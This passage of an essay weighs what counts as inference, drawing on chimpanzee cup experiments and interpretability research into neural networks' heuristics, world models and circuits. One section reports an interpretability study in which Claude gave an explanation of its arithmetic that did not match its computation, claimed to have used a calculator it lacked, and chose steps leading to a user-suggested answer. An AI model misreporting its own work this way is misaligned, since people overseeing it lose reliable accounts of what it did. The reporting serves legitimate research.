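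The machine has no state that stands for the rain. If it had one, changing that state should affect its replies about the streets, the washing and the picnic. In the table, each of these replies is a separate entry. The less demanding views can therefore exclude the machine, but only if they require premises and conclusions to be states that the system can use in more than one way.

The gloomy man does have such states. He can think about suffering in many contexts, and his thought about fun causes his thought about suffering. But the one belief does not depend on the other. If an association included that dependence and extended to new cases, Buckner could reasonably say that it had become a simple inference. Boghossian would still ask whether the thinker took one thing to support the other.

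### Under which cup?

Animal psychologists have mostly studied *inference by exclusion*: the food is under A or B, it isn't under A, so it is under B. An experimenter hides food under one of two cups and shows the animal that one cup is empty. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy, 2026) reports that great apes, capuchin monkeys, dogs, pigs, goats and grey parrots have all succeeded at versions of this task. In a study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues that Melis discusses, chimpanzees chose correctly on 95 per cent of trials. But an animal could choose correctly by avoiding the empty cup, without expecting anything about the other one.

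Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, describe a task that this rule would not solve. An experimenter hid a whole grape under one of two cups, behind a screen. The chimpanzee chose a cup, which stayed closed. The experimenter then lifted the other cup and took it away, along with the grape if it was there, and offered the chimpanzee a new choice between its own cup and half a grape in plain view. The chimpanzee should keep its cup if the other one was empty, because its own must then hold the whole grape, and take the half if the other cup held the grape.

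In both conditions, the chimpanzee faced the same closed cup and the same half grape, so the rule "avoid the empty cup" could not have guided its choice. When the other cup was empty, the experimenter mimed removing a grape so that the movements would match. On average, the nine chimpanzees took the half grape on about 13 per cent of trials when the other cup had been empty and on about 71 per cent when it had held the grape. Six of the nine adjusted their choices to what they had seen. Their performance did not improve over the sessions, which is some evidence that they had not learned a rule during the test.

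Jones and Call don't claim that this is deduction. Before the other cup was lifted, the chimpanzee's cup had an even chance of holding the grape, and an even chance of a whole grape is worth about as much as a certain half. Anything that raised or lowered the chimpanzee's estimate could therefore have changed its choice. Other results also suggest caution. When Engelmann and colleagues hid one piece of food under a single cup and another under one of a pair of cups, chimpanzees chose the single cup, which was certain to hold food, only 51 per cent of the time. Melis replies that this task also requires comparing probabilities, so failing it doesn't show that chimpanzees solved the easier task without logic.

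Whether or not the chimpanzee is deducing, its choice depends on what it has learned in a way that the gloomy man's thought doesn't. Buckner's and Siegel's accounts could count the choice as inference. There is also some evidence for the feeling of confidence that Melis describes. In an earlier experiment, the chimpanzees gave up their chosen cup for half a grape on about 11 per cent of trials when they had watched the experimenter hide the whole grape, and on about 53 per cent when they hadn't. Broome's account is harder to apply, because nobody knows whether a step seems right to a chimpanzee in his sense.

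Boghossian excludes animals because he doubts they could have chosen to reason differently. But he says he is picking out the kind of inference that matters for judging how rational people are. He allows that animals may move from one representation to another because of the representations' contents, so his conclusion doesn't imply that the chimpanzee is only associating one thing with another.

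### A rule that imitates inference

An ape can also get the right answer by a rule of thumb. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) hid one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups. An ape that finds food under its first cup should switch to the other pair, because the remaining cup in the first pair must be empty. If it finds nothing, it should stay with the first pair, because the remaining cup must hold the food. One young orangutan switched about 90 per cent of the time after finding food and 8 per cent of the time after an empty cup.

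The orangutan could have been reasoning or using the heuristic "win, switch; lose, stay". To find out which, the experimenters sometimes hid both pieces in the same pair, so that an ape that found one piece should now stay. The orangutan always looked in the right pair first, but then sometimes switched to the empty pair, as the heuristic requires. These errors could also mean that the mixture of trials had confused her and she was guessing. Jones and Call suggest that an ape might begin by working out the answer and, over many trials for small rewards, settle into a rule that takes less effort.

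Heuristics and reasoning are compatible, because a person can reason *with* a heuristic. Consider the person who judges Milan larger than Modena because only Milan is a regional capital. Suppose they have memorised the rule that a regional capital is probably larger than a city that isn't one. They believe the conclusion because of the premises and take the premises to support it, although they may have no idea why the rule works. Boghossian explicitly allows for inferences in which the thinker doesn't know which principle justifies the step. The rule also seems right to them, as Broome requires. If they applied it to state capitals in the United States, they would wrongly conclude that Albany is larger than New York City, but they could stop using the rule there once they discovered the mistake.

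The person ignores everything else they know about the two cities, but reasoning doesn't have to use all the available evidence. It does require understanding what the rule is about. Block mentions someone who memorises suitable replies in Chinese without knowing the language. That person is following a rule for producing sounds and isn't reasoning about the subject of the replies.

People may also follow a rule without believing the answer it produces. The volunteers whom Bobadilla-Suarez and Love instructed to use take-the-best were reasoning more about the instructions than about the countries. They could work out which country the instructions required them to pick without believing it was really ahead.

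Many heuristics involve no reasoning of this kind. A fielder can speed up to keep the ball rising steadily in view without forming any new belief about the ball. An ant that accepts or rejects a nest after crossing its own trail is a less clear case. On Buckner's account, it would matter whether the ant can respond flexibly to its information, and the trail-crossing experiments do not settle this.

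### What the interpreter still decides

Some of these criteria depend more on an interpreter than others do. Someone has to decide which replies are "sensible" before we can say that Block's machine gives them, and Block grants his opponents a definition only for the sake of argument. Responsibility partly reflects our practices. We tell a child not to jump to conclusions, but we don't say this to a calculator. We could start scolding chimpanzees for careless reasoning without any change in how they choose between cups. Boghossian could reply that responsibility rests on control, and that whether a chimpanzee has control is a fact about the chimpanzee.

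Whether a conclusion rests on a premise is a causal question, which experimenters can investigate by changing the premise. But they first have to say what the premise is. Tanney argues that we ascribe beliefs to people to make sense of what they do, so it is no surprise that their beliefs and actions fit together. She compares asking why they fit with asking why so many chess games end in checkmate. The games end that way because checkmate is the goal, and we wouldn't look for the explanation inside the pieces.

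Saying that the chimpanzee believes the grape is under its cup does more than describe its choice if it also predicts what the chimpanzee would do in other situations, and we can test whether it does. "The grape is under my cup" and "this is the cup to keep" both lead the chimpanzee to turn down the half grape. But suppose it had just eaten so many grapes that it no longer wanted one, and could exchange its cup for a piece of apple. Only "this is the cup to keep" would still lead it to keep the cup.

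## Heuristics found inside neural networks

Researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes, change one, and run the network again on the same input. This is close to changing a single belief in an animal, which experimenters can't do. They can feed a chimpanzee grapes before a test, but they can't change only its belief about a cup.

A *neural network* is a program made of layers of simple units, or *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough, so the designers choose the layers and the training examples but don't write the procedure the network follows. A *language model* is a network that receives text in short pieces, or *tokens*, and scores every possible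 next token. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

### Changing one part at a time

To learn which procedure a network uses, researchers find a part that might do a certain job, alter it, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis implies.

Researchers often train a small separate program, a *probe*, to read a fact from a network's activations. But a part can carry information that nothing uses, as the bearings of Watt's steam engine do, so researchers also need to intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses the fact.

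In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used *activation patching*, a common kind of intervention, to study how language models do arithmetic. They gave a model the problem "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. Then they gave it "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one part of the model with the stored output from the first problem. If that part matters for the answer, the model should become less likely to produce 158 and more likely to produce 38.

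They measured the effect by averaging two proportional changes. If *P* is a probability before the patch and *P*\* the probability after it, the effect is

½ × [(*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158)].

Suppose the patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The relative changes are 2 and 0.5, and the effect is their average, 1.25. A part that plays no role would score about zero.

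### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models released between 2021 and 2024. They describe Llama 3 with eight billion weights in most detail. In that model, a few parts copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the end of the arithmetic problem, and neurons in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. Researchers call such a subset of a network a *circuit*. When the team replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with averages, the model kept about 96 per cent of its performance by their measure. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough.

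Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. No single neuron of this kind can pick out 158. But if one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results below 165, only 158 gets support from all three.

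The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types like these, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the type's pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. They also predicted from a problem alone which neurons the model would need to solve it. Switching off those neurons lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other patterns.

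They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Each neuron's rule counts as a heuristic because it ignores most of the information in the problem. The bag as a whole is still a procedure. It works more like the balance than the ball machine, since every active neuron adds to the scores and none stops the others. This explains why the model often got the right answer after losing one type of neuron.

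The bag of heuristics fails on some problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the heuristic types themselves, by looking for patterns that people would recognize. Their result may also depend on how the models receive numbers. Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that a child lines up in columns. A model that receives digits one at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

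### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two routes that run in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first route narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the second shows that it ends in 5, the answer has to be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

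When someone asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is how people usually explain addition in the texts a model learns from. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition, but its explanation didn't come from observing how it added. People can be wrong about their own procedures too, as Banavar and Bansak found.

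What a model writes while it works on a problem is sometimes more accurate. When a longer problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written step matched the internal computation the researchers observed, which took the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and think it guessed. In another case, a person had suggested an answer, and the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to it.

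The same study describes something very like a heuristic for deciding whether to answer. The researchers worked with *features*, patterns of activity that a second network had learned to pick out. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when someone asks the model a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

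This rule treats a familiar name as a sign that the model knows the answer, which is often but not always true. Asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, a mistake we would expect from the rule. The features for a known answer were weakly active, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer instead. The researchers caution that they often had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get such effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

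### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler predicted where a planet would be by treating its orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force between the planet and the sun. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force.

A network with 109 million weights learned from ten million simulated solar systems, given only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. It predicted the next position almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The network was then trained on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it already represented masses and distances as in Newton's theory, but its predictions were poor.

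Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different laws. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

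The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate heuristic for each kind of task. The "as if" is needed because they tested what the network could easily learn next and did not trace how it predicts orbits. It could have been using something like Kepler's ellipses, which don't require forces. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the network has a fuller model, because it applies to agents that can reach many different goals.

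*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to the training make a large difference. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together in space. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. It represented a planet's circular path as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances inaccurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

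They therefore trained networks on ordinary coordinates and added noise to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the networks could use. Networks with a long history fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, while those with a very short history came to represent the force.

The law of gravity can be used to predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is at (1, 0) after a time of 0.2. Without gravity, it would repeat that step and reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. The first two positions alone would not be enough to fit an ellipse, because many ellipses pass through any two points.

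The two kinds of network can predict the same orbit by different procedures, and which procedure a network learns depends partly on how much of the orbit's past it can use as input. So Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that networks of this type can learn Newton's law.

### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. The researchers could read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations.

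The experimenters then changed the network's activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The activations therefore count as an internal model of the board, and that model can be wrong, as it was after the experimenters changed it.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's representation of the board is simpler to read if each disc is classed as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. The first researchers had used black and white, which differs slightly from how the network divides up the board.

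Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello by giving them new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on that board were the same as on the real one. The network had kept track of enough of the board for its original task, much as Craik expected of any model.

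On the forum LessWrong in 2024, others who examined an Othello network concluded that it works out the board using many small rules, another bag of heuristics. The network could still have an internal model, since that term describes what the activations represent and how the network uses them, while "bag of heuristics" describes how it computes them.

### Eighty-five circuits for one answer

These findings assume that researchers can tell which description of a network is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

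One network, with only two inner layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A person could work this out in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used.

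They first looked for circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. Then they tried to read each neuron as a simple logical step. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

Part of the freedom comes from deciding which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 or 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1.1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count everything above 0.2 as 1, but it computes "and" if we count only values above 0.8. Although Dewhurst could say that the neuron does the same thing on either reading, the two readings suggest different accounts of the steps that lead to the answer.

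Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods and looking for neurons that matched the steps of each. A match passed the test only if changing a step always had the same effect on the answer as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including at least one for each method.

The 85 circuits are less worrying than they sound, because a network can really contain several circuits that are each sufficient for the task. Showing that a circuit is sufficient also doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed interventions. But "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few situations in which a wrong description could fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of acceptable descriptions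 fell, at least up to four functions. That number rose steeply in larger networks, however, and a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had at least 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might not need a single explanation of a network if several are equally good for predicting and controlling it. That is reasonable for an engineer. Researchers who want to know which procedure the network uses can keep testing if the explanations imply different results under some further intervention. If two explanations implied the same result for every intervention anyone could make, it is hard to see what would make one correct rather than the other.

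### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output.

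Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The two most important are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every possible output can result from some pattern of activations in each layer. The map can then recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and produce activations that give the right output, so whoever sets up the map has done the computation, as with Putnam's rock.

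They also showed this in practice with a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then picks the name of the person who receives the mango. A complicated enough map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, even though these models can't complete the sentence.

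One restriction that can block this requires each variable to correspond to its own group of neurons, similar to Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions. A looser restriction allows only linear maps, which read each variable from weighted sums of activations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps matched almost perfectly only after the model had learned the task, so the match reflected what the model could do.

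Another restriction is that the map must also work on new cases. The complicated map failed when the researchers tested it on names that were not in its training data. This restriction seems the most useful, because it doesn't require us to assume how networks store information. It is also close to Chalmers's counterfactual conditions. But the new cases must differ enough from the training data, since the same map did well on new sentences with familiar names.

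Linear maps also have problems. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained lists of numbers that change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. One list produced four unrelated kinds of behaviour when added at four strengths. Two other lists each produced one behaviour when added separately, but together they produced an unrelated third. Many researchers would instead expect such a list to stand for one concept, and adding more of it to strengthen that concept.

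Someone could object that training shaped these lists to have strange effects, and that the model might never produce such activations by itself. Hewitt replies that the usual ways of finding directions are no more natural, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. This challenge is fair, and until someone meets it, a linear map is a sensible restriction to try but doesn't guarantee that a description is correct.

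### Are neurons natural parts?

A single neuron is a better candidate for a natural part of the network than an arbitrary combination of activations. Whether or not anyone interprets it, the network calculates each neuron's activation separately, multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to what the later layers receive.

For years, most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong units to study, because a single one could respond to things as different as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They believed networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, so they trained second networks to separate the concepts into features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations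 as separate cases. In one open language model, roughly 90 per cent of these cases have one main job, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023 Cammarata's own automated project had found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable.

Some neurons that seem to have unrelated functions have only broadened an earlier one. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing".

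In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two otherwise unrelated subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to it.

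In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested how well such descriptions predict neurons' activity. AI agents wrote short descriptions of what neurons respond to, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied, the network's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent.

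Large models are still complicated. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their error may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if we can describe each neuron's job in a sentence, nobody could follow the whole procedure by reading 286,000 sentences.

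Treating neurons as the natural units also doesn't remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because they already used single neurons as the units in their circuits and logical interpretations. Knowing a machine's natural parts rules out arbitrary groupings like those in Putnam's proof, but it doesn't settle which parts to include in an explanation or how finely to describe what they do. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is.

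An observer therefore has some choice in how to describe a neuron, but the neuron's behavior limits that choice. We can say that a neuron "promotes John" or that it "promotes a common first name". The second description is wrong if the neuron doesn't also promote "Peter" and "Mary".

### What a correct proof leaves open

Llama 3's arithmetic mistakes are those of an older model. In 2026, newer AI models produced computer-checked proofs that settled mathematical problems open for decades. These proofs don't by themselves rule out that the models use a bag of heuristics.

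A proof checker examines each line of the finished proof, and would accept the same proof whether it came from a person, a language model or random typing. A model that correctly proves an open problem can't have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. But it may still have used heuristics, as human mathematicians do in the kind of search that Simon described.

An unreliable process can even produce reliable results. Suppose each attempt at a proof has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the attempts are independent, and a checker rejects every failure. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. That proof would be as correct as one found on the first attempt by someone who saw why the theorem had to be true.

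Researchers would have to look inside a current model to learn how it found a proof, because its written reasoning may leave out much of the process. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to break models down into all their parts, partly because current safety work needs answers sooner.

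Some newer work looks for the parts of a model's activity that matter most for reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have a small set of representations that they can put into words and use flexibly, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers can change these representations and observe the effects. Block's stored-reply machine has no such representations, so it could never provide this kind of evidence. It is harder to design an intervention that would show whether a model also meets Boghossian's taking condition.
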